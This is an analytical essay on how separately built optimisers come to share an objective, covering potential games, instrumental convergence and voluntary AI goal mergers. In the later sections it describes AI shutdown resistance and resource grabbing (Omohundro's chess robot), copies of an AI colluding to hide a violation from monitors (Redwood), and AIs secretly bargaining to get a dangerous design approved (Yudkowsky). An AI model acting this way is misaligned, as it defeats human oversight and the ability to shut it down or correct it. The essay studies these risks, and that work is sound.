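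| Price and stock | Nonstrategic part | Remainder, original scores | Remainder, changed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, large | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| High, large | 4, 2 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| High, small | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Low, small | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

With the original scores, the two programs have identical remainders, so they have the incentives of a team. With the changed scores, each program gains what the other loses, as in matching pennies. The nonstrategic part is the same in both cases and is the only reason the two peaks of the original game have different totals.

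Most games mix the potential and cyclic parts. Suppose the stocking scores are 3.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, a mix of three parts original scores to one part changed scores. The gains around the cycle now sum to −2, so there is no exact potential. The split assigns −0.5 to each of the four steps as the cyclic part and leaves a potential of 0, −1.5, 0 and −1.5. The gains computed from this potential are each off by half a point but have the correct sign, so programs that take turns still settle at one of the same two peaks, even without an exact potential.

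One conflict can be enough to stop a larger group from settling. Candogan and colleagues describe three drivers, A, B and C, who each choose between two roads. A wants to avoid both of the others. B wants to avoid C, but C wants to be on the same road as B. A could settle if B and C did, but B wants to switch whenever they share a road and C wants to switch whenever they don't, so the three never settle on fixed choices.

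*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this split to define a measure of how much of a game is potential, which is zero for a purely cyclic game. Calculating it requires every player's full table of scores. The shop's owner would have to get these tables from two firms that may regard them as trade secrets.

### The price of anarchy

Some situations satisfy all the equalities because of how they work. In a *congestion game*, players choose among shared facilities, such as roads or computers, and each facility's cost depends on how many players use it. Rosenthal constructed an exact potential for every such game in 1973. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on balancing an AI agent's autonomy with its safety, recounts that Monderer and Shapley later proved that every exact potential game has the same structure as some congestion game. Separately built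 programs that compete for the same computers could easily be in a congestion game without their makers arranging it.

Suppose four firms' programs each send a job to one of two servers. The shared server takes one minute per job if it has one job, two minutes per job if it has two, and so on. The other server takes 4.5 minutes per job, however many it has. The potential is one minute for the first job on the shared server, two for the second and so on, plus 4.5 for each job on the other server. When one program switches servers to shorten its own wait, it also lowers the potential.

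| Jobs on the shared server | Total waiting time | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |

All four programs end up on the shared server, where each waits four minutes. Leaving would add half a minute to a program's wait. The total wait is 16 minutes, but it would have been 13 with two programs on each server.

The potential also predicts what happens if the circumstances change, as the causal test for a single agent requires. If an upgrade cuts the other server's time to 2.5 minutes, the potential is lowest with two jobs on the shared server, while the total wait is lowest with one. The programs settle on two, which minimises the potential, a quantity no customer or firm would have thought to ask for. An observer who assumed they were minimising the total wait would have predicted wrongly both before and after the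 upgrade.

The *price of anarchy* measures this loss. Schneider and Kirkpatrick, in *Selfish vs. Unselfish Optimization of Network Creation*, define it as the cost of the worst stable outcome among selfish players divided by the lowest cost they could achieve by cooperating. For the servers it is 16/13, or about 1.23. The shop has scores to maximise rather than costs to minimise, so its ratio is the best total divided by the worst stable total, which is 9/7, or about 1.29. As more players join, the ratio grows in some games and stays the same in others.

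Schneider and Kirkpatrick simulated 100 agents building a communication network. Each agent could buy links to others at a fixed price and also paid for every hop its messages made. Selfish agents considered only their own costs. Unselfish agents considered the cost of their own links plus the length of everyone's routes. Whenever an unselfish agent changed its links, the cost it considered changed by exactly as much as the cost of the whole network, so the whole network's cost is an exact potential.

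This is the most favourable case for the group, because the agents improve the function an outside planner would choose. But the unselfish agents did not always find the best network. Only a link's owner could remove it, so an agent sometimes could not get rid of a poorly placed link that another agent had bought. Some runs never settled, because the simulation allowed neutral moves, and the proof that players must stop covers only moves that bring a real gain. For example, if a link cost as much as ten hops and shortened the routes between five pairs of agents by one hop each way, buying it changed nothing overall. Through such moves, the network could drift among equally good forms until the run reached its limit of 10,000 steps.

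### Learning agents in games that unfold over time

What the shop's programs do today affects the conditions they face later. Food left over today is part of tomorrow's stock, and a price rise today may drive away customers for weeks. Researchers model such situations as *Markov games*, in which the current state and the players' actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *Markov potential game* as one with a potential that changes by exactly as much as a player's long-run score whenever that player alone changes its policy. Any combination of policies that maximises the potential is again a Nash equilibrium.

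It is harder for a game to meet this definition, because a move can change the future as well as today's scores. *Reinforcement Learning* lists two typical sets of conditions that are sufficient:

- The players' actions have no effect on the next state, and the rewards in each state form a potential game. This could fit programs that respond to the weather or the day of the week.
- The next state does not depend on the current one, and each reward separates into a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the actions.

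The shop meets neither set of conditions, because tomorrow's stock depends on both today's stock and today's orders. It could still have a potential function for some other reason, but its owner could not assume that it does.

When a Markov game has a potential, separate learners can find an equilibrium without sharing information about their objectives. In *independent policy gradient*, each learner repeatedly adjusts its own policy a little in the direction that raises its own long-run score. *The Oversight Game* recounts that Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2022 that such learners converge to Nash equilibria in Markov potential games, in a time that grows only polynomially with the precision required. In the same year, Fox and colleagues showed that a related method, independent natural policy gradient, always converges in these games even if the learners never shrink their steps. The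 two programs in the shop jump endlessly because they make large, all-or-nothing changes. Simultaneous moves don't make this inevitable, since these learners also adjust all at once. But the equilibria they reach need not be good ones, for the same reasons as in a single round.

Later work relaxes the requirement of an exact match. In a *Markov α-potential game*, the change in the function has to match each player's gain only to within a margin α. If players ignore gains of α or less, every switch they make still raises the function, so players who take turns must still stop in a finite game. In the shop with mixed scores, the programs settled because the margin was half a point and every worthwhile move gained at least one point. The definition is useful only when α is small compared with the gains at stake, because any finite game qualifies if α is large enough.

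Research in 2026 has turned to less convenient conditions. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers learners that observe only part of the state, in games whose dynamics are decoupled between players. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers learners that update at different times, and applies its results to congestion games. Both papers assume that the game has a potential, at least approximately. Such work makes it more plausible that real learning systems would climb a shared function if one existed, but it does not show how often programs from different makers are in such a game.

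### An objective that no component has

The potential is a property of a particular combination of players. When the stocking program's maker changed its scores, the shared function disappeared, although the pricing program had not changed. If the owner moved the pricing program to another shop, it would keep its own scores but not the potential. So this route can produce an objective in effect, but not a merged objective. It requires no planning, communication or intelligence, because it works even with players that try options at random and keep the ones that raise their scores.

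A potential may describe the group only loosely, even when it is the group's objective in effect. The programs climb it from wherever they are, so they can stay on a lower peak that a single agent would leave. Two programs scored on the same profit can likewise stay with a narrow range and high prices. Random errors can help a group leave a lower peak, as they did in Helbing and Vicsek's simulation, and networks whose links adapt may also help.

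A potential also doesn't show whether its peaks are good for anyone. Suppose the pricing program's maker gives it ten extra points whenever the stock is small. The program receives the bonus at either price, so its behaviour and the potential don't change. But the bonus raises the total at a high price and a small stock from 7 to 17, while the total at a low price and a large stock stays at 9, so the ranking of the two peaks reverses. Candogan and colleagues proved that an adjustment of this kind, which changes no incentives, can turn any game into one whose stable outcomes are exactly those that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. Someone who watched only the programs' behaviour could therefore work out the function they jointly maximise and still not know which outcome their makers would prefer.

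People outside the game may have no influence on the function. The shop's customers, for example, would probably be better off with low prices and full shelves, but the two programs are equally likely to stay at either peak once they reach it. In Helbing and Vicsek's model, two populations that repel each other can separate into distinct clusters while their total success keeps rising. Helbing and Vicsek compare this separation to the formation of ghettos.

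## Different goals that call for the same means

Programs in a potential game can increase a shared function without planning. Systems that do plan could come to behave alike because many goals are easier to reach with more money, information or computing time. Writers on AI risk use the term *instrumental convergence* for the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. If the claim is true, separately built systems will often seek the same means, and how they affect one another will depend on which means those are.

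### The original argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a chess robot. If the robot can foresee that it won't win games while switched off, it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. It could win more with more computers, so it will try to break into other machines. It will also protect its goal of winning, because without that goal it would stop trying to win. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argued that the drive for resources arises because most goals require physical and computational resources, and having more usually allows a better outcome.

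Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the claim in general form. Some intermediate goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- *Self-preservation* helps because an agent that still exists later can usually do more for its goal.
- *Goal-content integrity* means keeping one's present final goals. An agent is more likely to serve a goal next year if it still has that goal next year.
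- *Cognitive enhancement* leads to better decisions.
- *Technological perfection* turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- *Resource acquisition* supplies those inputs.

Bostrom also gave exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may gain little from becoming cleverer, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has permanently attached itself to a rock. His strongest predictions about resources concern a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. He wrote that strategic considerations complicate the predictions for agents that may face others of similar power, in ways nobody yet fully understood. Any group of separately built optimisers is in that second situation.

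### The theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a precise version of part of the argument. They model the agent in a *Markov decision process*, which is a Markov game with one player. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the policy that collects the most reward.

Suppose the stocking program can either sign a permanent contract with wholesaler A or join a buying club, where it picks wholesaler B or C and stays there permanently. Only the long-run average reward matters, and the three wholesalers are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. The contract is better in the two of the six possible orders where A is worth the most, and the club is better in the other four.

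The general proof uses a swap. In any order where the contract is better, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes the club better. Swapping different orders produces different orders, so the club is better in at least as many orders as the contract is. With 99 alternatives to A, all of different value, A would be best in only one order in a hundred.

The same reasoning applies if A stands for being switched off. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, but if it stays on it can usually end up in many other states, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

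They define an agent's *power* in a state s as the average, over possible reward functions, of

(1 − γ)/γ × (V(s) − R(s)).

γ is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the next step relative to the present one. V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. If each wholesaler's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the program's power is 1/2 once it has signed the contract and 2/3 once it has joined the club, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3.

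The theorem requires a finite number of states, an agent that can observe the state, and an optimal policy. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, with only the names of the states changed. "Most" counts every reassignment of the rewards equally, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers try to choose good rewards and so won't pick among the reassignments at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement and extends the result to any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of the outcomes, provided that changing the goal can redirect the choice.

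Neither result shows that an agent will take resources from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why this would happen. Their model contains one agent and treats everything else as its environment. If that agent is the stocking program, then the pricing program, like the weather, is part of its environment.

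### Useful means and actual pursuit

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates Bostrom's claim that certain means would help with many goals from his claim that many agents will pursue those means. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Likewise, loyalty-card data would help both of the shop's programs, but a program that lost points for every customer record it opened might never request the data.

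Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. He draws a value independently for each way the world might turn out, from distributions that are symmetrical around the same average. If the agent has just two options, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever they are, so taking resources has no general advantage over leaving them alone.

Gallow finds that random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that lead to more choices later. The first bias can be small. Suppose one of three options has a certain outcome and each of the others is an even bet between two outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes come from the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. Gallow finds no bias towards the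 other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

The buying club is consistent with Gallow's results, because joining it leads to a further choice. It is harder to say whether taking resources also keeps options open. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans may not, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. More basically, arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two existing accounts and finds that neither supports the dangerous conclusions.

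These criticisms seem strong against the claim that almost any possible mind would seize resources. They are weaker against the more modest claim that commercial programs with different objectives may seek some of the same means. Makers choose objectives such as raising margins, cutting waste or getting more clicks, rather than random ones, and better sales records help with all three. Shared means could therefore be more common among products for similar businesses than among agents with random desires. But makers can limit how far a program pursues such means, for example by penalising its use of data.

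### Rival and non-rival means

When a pricing program and a stocking program both try to get more computing time, they are optimising for different outcomes, because each tries to get the time for itself. Computing time and budgets are *rival* means, because whatever one program uses is unavailable to the other.

Suppose the shop's computer has eight free hours each night. Each program gains 3 points for each of its first four hours and 1 point for each hour after that. An equal split gives both programs 12 points. But if one could reserve the hours first, it would take all eight and score 16, gaining 4 points while the other program lost all 12 of its own.

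The programs might still have reason to coordinate. If both submit dummy jobs to hold their places in the queue, and this wastes two hours a night, each gets three useful hours and 9 points. A fixed schedule would give each 12. Both could therefore prefer the schedule to competing, though each would take more than its share if it could. Omohundro observed that in an agent with many components, conflict between individually rational parts often makes the whole irrational.

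More capable agents do not necessarily handle such conflicts better. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studies AI agents that compete for finite resources. He notes that agents from different developers already compete for charging slots, bandwidth and priority in traffic.

Optimisers that compete for a limited means can also share an objective in effect, as four programs did when they competed for two servers. But if the servers had favoured some programs over others, the programs' goal of short waits might not have produced a shared function.

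Other means are *non-rival*, meaning one component can use them without leaving less for the rest. A component that obtains one therefore helps the others too. Once the owner has paid for the loyalty-card data, both programs can read it. Both also benefit from a till that records sales correctly, whichever of them reports a fault.

Even so, a non-rival means can cause conflict. One program's use of the data leaves as much for the other, but money spent on one data feed can't be spent on another, so the programs may conflict over which feed to buy. And if the owner plans to renew only the program with the better score, each can improve its chances by keeping useful data from the other.

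### Who pays for a discovery

Suppose the owner adds a third program, which plans staff shifts, and a fault in the till starts to corrupt the sales records. Any of the three programs could find the fault. The program that searches loses 6 points because its own work stops in the meantime, and each program then gains 4 points from the repaired records. A second search adds nothing.

If one program searches, the group gains 12 points and uses up 6, for a net gain of 6. But the program that searches receives only 4 points and uses up all 6, so it loses 2. If each program counts only its own score for the day, none of them will search, even though the repair would help all three.

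If the search uses up only 3 points, the finder gains 1 and the group gains 9. A program now does better to search if no other program will, but it gains 4 if it waits while another searches, so each still does best by leaving the search to another. If the programs decide one after another, with each informed of the earlier choices, the last will search if the first two have not. If they decide independently and at the same time, the only equilibrium in which all three behave alike has each program searching with a probability of about 13%, and then nobody searches about 65% of the time. A rota would solve this problem, because the program whose turn it is still gains by searching when the others don't.

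Both versions of the example have an exact potential. The first program to search changes its own score by 4 minus the cost, and each additional program that searches lowers its own score by the cost.

| Programs that search | Group's gain, cost 6 | Potential, cost 6 | Group's gain, cost 3 | Potential, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −8 | 6 | −2 |
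| 3 | −6 | −14 | 3 | −5 |

The group's gain is highest with one search at a cost of either 3 or 6. The potential is also highest with one search at a cost of 3, but at a cost of 6 it is highest with none.

Selfish programs could make the discovery, despite the net loss to whichever one searches, if the situation repeated. Suppose a new fault appears every month and three programs take turns to search. Over three months, each program loses 6 points once by searching and gains 4 points every month, so it ends 6 points ahead. If the others would stop searching for good after one program skipped its turn, that program would avoid a net loss of 2 points now but miss out on 4 points in each of the next two months. It will take its turn if it gives each month at least 37% of the weight of the month before. A program whose maker scores it only on the current month has no reason to take its turn.

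Transferring points could also work. If each of the other two programs gave 2 points to the finder, all three would end 2 points ahead. Someone would have to enforce the transfers, though, because each program would score higher if only the other one made the transfer.

The third possibility is that each program's objective includes the others' scores. If a program counts each point another gains as a fraction w of a point of its own, the search is worth −2 + 8w to it, so it will search if w is more than a quarter. If all three count one another's points in full, the search is worth 6 to each, which is the group's net gain. They then have a merged objective, but only because the example assumes that they count one another's points, not because they share an interest in accurate records.

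The cost of the search could help an observer tell these cases apart. A single agent that maximised the group's gain would search at any cost below 12, while a selfish program in a one-off situation would search only at a cost below 4. If a program searched at a cost of 6, an observer could infer that something other than immediate self-interest was involved, but not whether it was repetition, payment or concern. The same ambiguity applies to the OpenAI agents that bore costs for their peers in July 2026.

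### Goals of the same form

Copies of one program can have different goals even when they have the same code and instructions. Suppose the owner opens a second branch and runs a copy of the stocking program there. Each copy loses points when food spoils in its own branch. If the owner lets the branches send stock to each other, each copy can protect its score by sending the other branch yoghurt that expires tomorrow. The two copies could then send the same yoghurt back and forth all day.

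The copies' goals are *self-referring*. "Keep waste low in my branch" refers to a different branch in each copy, so their goals have the same form but are not the same goal. Similarly, if two systems each aim to maximise "my reward", the first aims to maximise its own reward, R₁, and the second R₂. Maximising R₁ may not increase R₂ at all. If the instruction had been to keep waste low across both branches, the copies would have had one goal, and sending old yoghurt to the other branch would help only if that branch could sell it.

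Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies this distinction to AI systems that mainly want to score well in training or evaluation. It describes its analysis as speculative, and points out that a system that wants reward only for its current task has no goal in common with other copies of itself. One copy would report another's misbehaviour if doing so earned it reward. This could make such systems useful as monitors of their own copies, because a monitor that hid a violation would risk its own reward and gain nothing.

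Redwood Research considers this protection incomplete. A more ambitious AI system could promise many selfish copies a reward for their help, and they might then cooperate without sharing its aim. Some systems might want to remain in use, which could give both the monitor and the copy it monitors a reason to hide a scandal that would get them withdrawn. An ambitious goal might also arise in one copy and spread to others through shared memory or messages, and only then would the copies have a merged objective.

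Self-preservation shows the difference between sharing a goal and needing the same means. Two systems that each pursue their own reward both have reason to stay switched on. But LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* says that if two AI systems have the same goal, the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave everything to the other. If a system did this with no prospect of reward, that would be good evidence that the two shared a goal. Bostrom suggests that, for the same reason, software agents that can copy themselves may care less about the survival of a particular copy than about the survival of their goals.

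### Why shared means leave goals separate

Components that need the same means tend to coordinate when the means is non-rival and the component that obtains it gains more than it gives up, or when repeated interaction or compensation makes up that component's loss. They tend to conflict when the means is rival, or when they compete for something else that the means would help them win. The same two programs can cooperate to keep the sales records accurate by day and compete for the computer at night. This can happen without a change in either program's objective, so the pricing program can share every record it has while still optimising only for margin.

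Instrumental convergence is also a reason to expect goals to stay different. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals, and a preference for preserving one's desires is among the few biases that Gallow confirms. A program that could foresee the effects of adopting a common goal would usually expect to achieve less of its present one. If this is right, programs that plan more should be more resistant to drifting into a shared objective.

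*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the premise, arguing that an agent can abandon a goal without violating instrumental rationality, because it no longer has the goal that the abandoned means would have served. But even if rationality permits an agent to change its goals, that gives it no reason to change them towards another agent's.

Bostrom allows that some agents do have such a reason. An agent might miss a profitable deal because its partners do not trust it to keep its word. It could then benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal, provided that its partners can check that it has. Goal-directed systems could in principle bargain their way to a common objective like this, but each would first have to judge the bargain worthwhile by its existing goals.

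## Would goal-directed systems choose to merge their goals?

An agent that adopts promise-keeping to win a deal changes only part of what it values. Two agents could go further and replace both their objectives with a single one they negotiated. The agents would intend this merger even though no designer did.

### The case for merging

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and some good deals fail because each side hides information. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds *agency costs*, the losses from managers and staff serving their own interests instead of the owners'.

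The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *trade or merge?* (2008), argued that AI systems could merge more easily than companies. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and property to it. They would need to check its design only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. AIs that could rewrite themselves might instead all adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they had. Dai noted that this process could stop when two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

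Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws with people as with each other. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. He also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't, so this safety feature would put an AI at a disadvantage if merging is an advantage.

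Yudkowsky (2022) claimed in *AGI Ruin* that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people try to play them off against each other. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and has a hidden goal of making staples, while a second AI checks the designs and has a hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. People could not join such a deal, because they can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

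Neither AI in this example changes its goal, so behaving as a single agent, in Yudkowsky's sense, may require only coordination. Dai's argument is more demanding. It assumes that:

- each AI has an objective that can be combined with the other's;
- the two can agree on terms that both prefer to staying separate;
- each can verify what the new system will pursue;
- each can hand over everything it controls and keep nothing back;
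- merging costs less than continuing to trade.

Of these conditions, Yudkowsky's argument needs only the agreement on terms and a way to verify commitments. Other writers expect the opposite outcome from a world with many AIs. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* describes the Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future*, which predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution.

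### What a merged system would maximise

Dai's weighted average has a basis in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a version for a machine that acts on behalf of two parties with utility functions U₁ and U₂. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. If the parties have the same beliefs about how the world works, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

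w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂, which are not negative and add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that each party judges uncertain outcomes by their expected utility, and that the machine can choose between policies at random. Suppose the shop's two programs have merged and can follow one of three plans. The first gives the pricing program 10 points and the stocking program 2, the second gives them 2 and 10, and the third gives each of them 5. Neither of the first two plans is better than the third for both programs. But a coin flip between the first two gives each program 6 points on average, so the third plan isn't Pareto-optimal. No weights would select it, because if the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 5 and one of the other plans always has a weighted sum of at least 6.

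The general proof uses the same idea. Critch and Russell treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two parties' expected utilities. Choosing randomly between two policies can achieve any point on the straight line between them, so the region of possible results is convex. At any Pareto-optimal point, a straight line can touch the region without passing through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights on the two parties' utilities.

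The parties still have to agree on the weights, because the theorem doesn't determine them. The theorem also describes how a merged system behaves, not how it works internally. Such a system could satisfy the theorem without computing a weighted sum, just as the programs in a potential game raise the value of a function that none of them contains.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Fixed weights can be wasteful if the parties have different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch showed that a Pareto-optimal machine must then use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also shift priority over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

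Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this bet to the split. No robot with fixed weights can offer it.

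A robot with shifting weights can. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, the probabilities they gave to red. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, while splitting it scores 20.

Even small differences in accuracy add up. If Alice gave a probability of 0.6 to each of ten successive observations and Bob gave each 0.5, their initially equal weights would become about 86% and 14%. So two systems could merge on equal terms and later have a joint objective that mostly served one of them. An observer who tested the merged system early and late could find two different objectives, even though the system had followed the same agreement throughout.

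Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They also note that the parties must remain willing to uphold the agreement after its implicit bets are settled. Bob has less reason to uphold it once he has lost the cake.

### A merger that both accept only as a gamble

Dai found a different difficulty with his own proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he argued that two rational AIs may refuse every merger into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one.

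The simplest version has two possible outcomes. One gives the first AI 1 point and the second nothing, and the other does the reverse. Suppose the AIs fight if they don't merge, and each then has a 40% chance of getting its point. Neither will accept a merger that is certain to give the other the point, but both will accept one decided by a fair coin flip, because it raises each AI's chance to 50%.

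A merged AI that maximises a weighted sum of the two original AIs' utilities has no reason to flip a coin between their preferred outcomes. If the first AI has weight w, its preferred outcome scores w and the second AI's scores 1 − w. A fair coin flip has an expected score of ½, the average of the two. If the weights are unequal, the outcome with the greater weight scores more than ½, so the merged AI picks it. If they are equal, both outcomes and the coin flip score ½, so the merged AI has no preference among them.

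This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. The coin flip is Pareto-optimal and maximises a weighted sum with equal weights, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a maximiser will choose it over the two outcomes that tie with it.

In Dai's example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets 1 point only if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, so they can't both succeed, and if each converts half, both fail. Dai supposes that one goal is slightly easier to achieve. Say a merged AI would have a 0.9 probability of success if it made paperclips and 0.8 if it made staples. If it weighted the two goals equally, it would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Choosing between the goals by coin flip would give the paperclip AI a 0.45 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.4 chance, but the merged AI would reject this because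 the expected total of 0.85 points is less than the 0.9 from always making paperclips.

Weights of 8/17 for paperclips and 9/17 for staples would restore the tie, since both goals would then score about 0.42. But any later evidence that one goal was slightly easier would break the tie, and the merged AI would drop the other goal completely.

The two AIs could avoid this problem by flipping the coin before they build the new AI, then giving the winner's objective all the weight. The new AI would be rational in the standard sense and wouldn't need to value gambles for their own sake. Dai's result therefore seems to weaken the case for merging less than it weakens the idea that a merged objective must be a compromise. The merged AI would pursue only one of the two original objectives, so an outsider who examined it could wrongly conclude that one AI had defeated the other.

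In Dai's second example, two AIs with different beliefs find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of its dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own combination, because the expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 45%. Trying either one would then be worth only 1.35, so it would try neither. The two AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

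Critch and Russell's rule removes this obstacle. Under their rule, a merged AI judges each guess by the beliefs of the AI that would benefit from it, so it tries both guesses and gives the contents to the AI that guessed correctly. They also proved that any Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for a single agent that believes a weighted coin has decided which party's beliefs are true, and that cares only about that party's utility. The merged AI can therefore count as rational, though its beliefs and values are no longer separate. In the case of the safe, merging under this rule gives each AI 2.7, the same as staying apart, so neither has a positive reason to merge.

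### Committees with vetoes

A group can avoid obvious waste without merging its members' goals. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that changes its pizza topping only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. It has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between pepperoni and mushrooms, it would swap them freely.

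This committee accepts only changes that harm no member, so nobody can lead it through a circle of trades that leaves it worse off. Wentworth argued that any consistent set of preferences over finitely many options can be represented by some committee of this kind. He also applied the idea to financial markets. Trade redistributes wealth among traders, which affects what the market does next, so in general a market has no utility function of its own.

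Four years later he changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee have reason to contract with one another until they act as a single utility maximiser. Their example has two people, who score three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

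John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, they always keep what they have, so David averages 2 and John 1.5. If both give up those vetoes in advance, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, so David averages 2.5 and John 2.

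The contract becomes unfair if one offer is more common. Suppose that three times in four they have the anchovy pizza and are offered pepperoni. David would average 2.5 if they always kept what they had, but 2.25 if both gave up their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a random contract, in which John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one in three. They then have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni as often as they would have had mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

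Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with gaps of this kind in its preferences is unstable, because its members can always gain by closing them. A group with no such gaps behaves like a maximiser of one utility function. They list several assumptions they had not yet dealt with, for instance that the members expect the same offers and agree on how to divide the gains. Their model also assumes that members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they consider each trade.

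The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, disputed this last assumption in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*. He pointed out that a group can avoid waste by looking ahead. Under his *Caprice Rule*, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that expects to be offered anchovy and then pepperoni won't stay with mushroom, and it doesn't need to rank anchovy against the other two. If it doesn't foresee the second offer, it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

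Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades will be available later. Thornley answered that an agent can plan with probabilities. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, after which they might be offered pepperoni, which David has promised to accept. John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3, so the first swap is worth at least 2 to him on average only if the chance of the pepperoni offer is 50% or more. At 40% it would average 1.8, so he would veto it. The pair would then keep the mushroom pizza, but they would not have passed up any plan that both expected to be better.

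Thornley seems right that avoiding waste doesn't force an agent to complete its preferences. But his rule suits a single agent with gaps in its preferences better than a group of separate agents. The rule would let John and David swap mushroom for anchovy and then stop, which would leave John worse off, so John would agree to the first swap only if David were bound to make the second. The group still needs an enforceable agreement, but it can cover one particular plan without a shared ranking of all the options.

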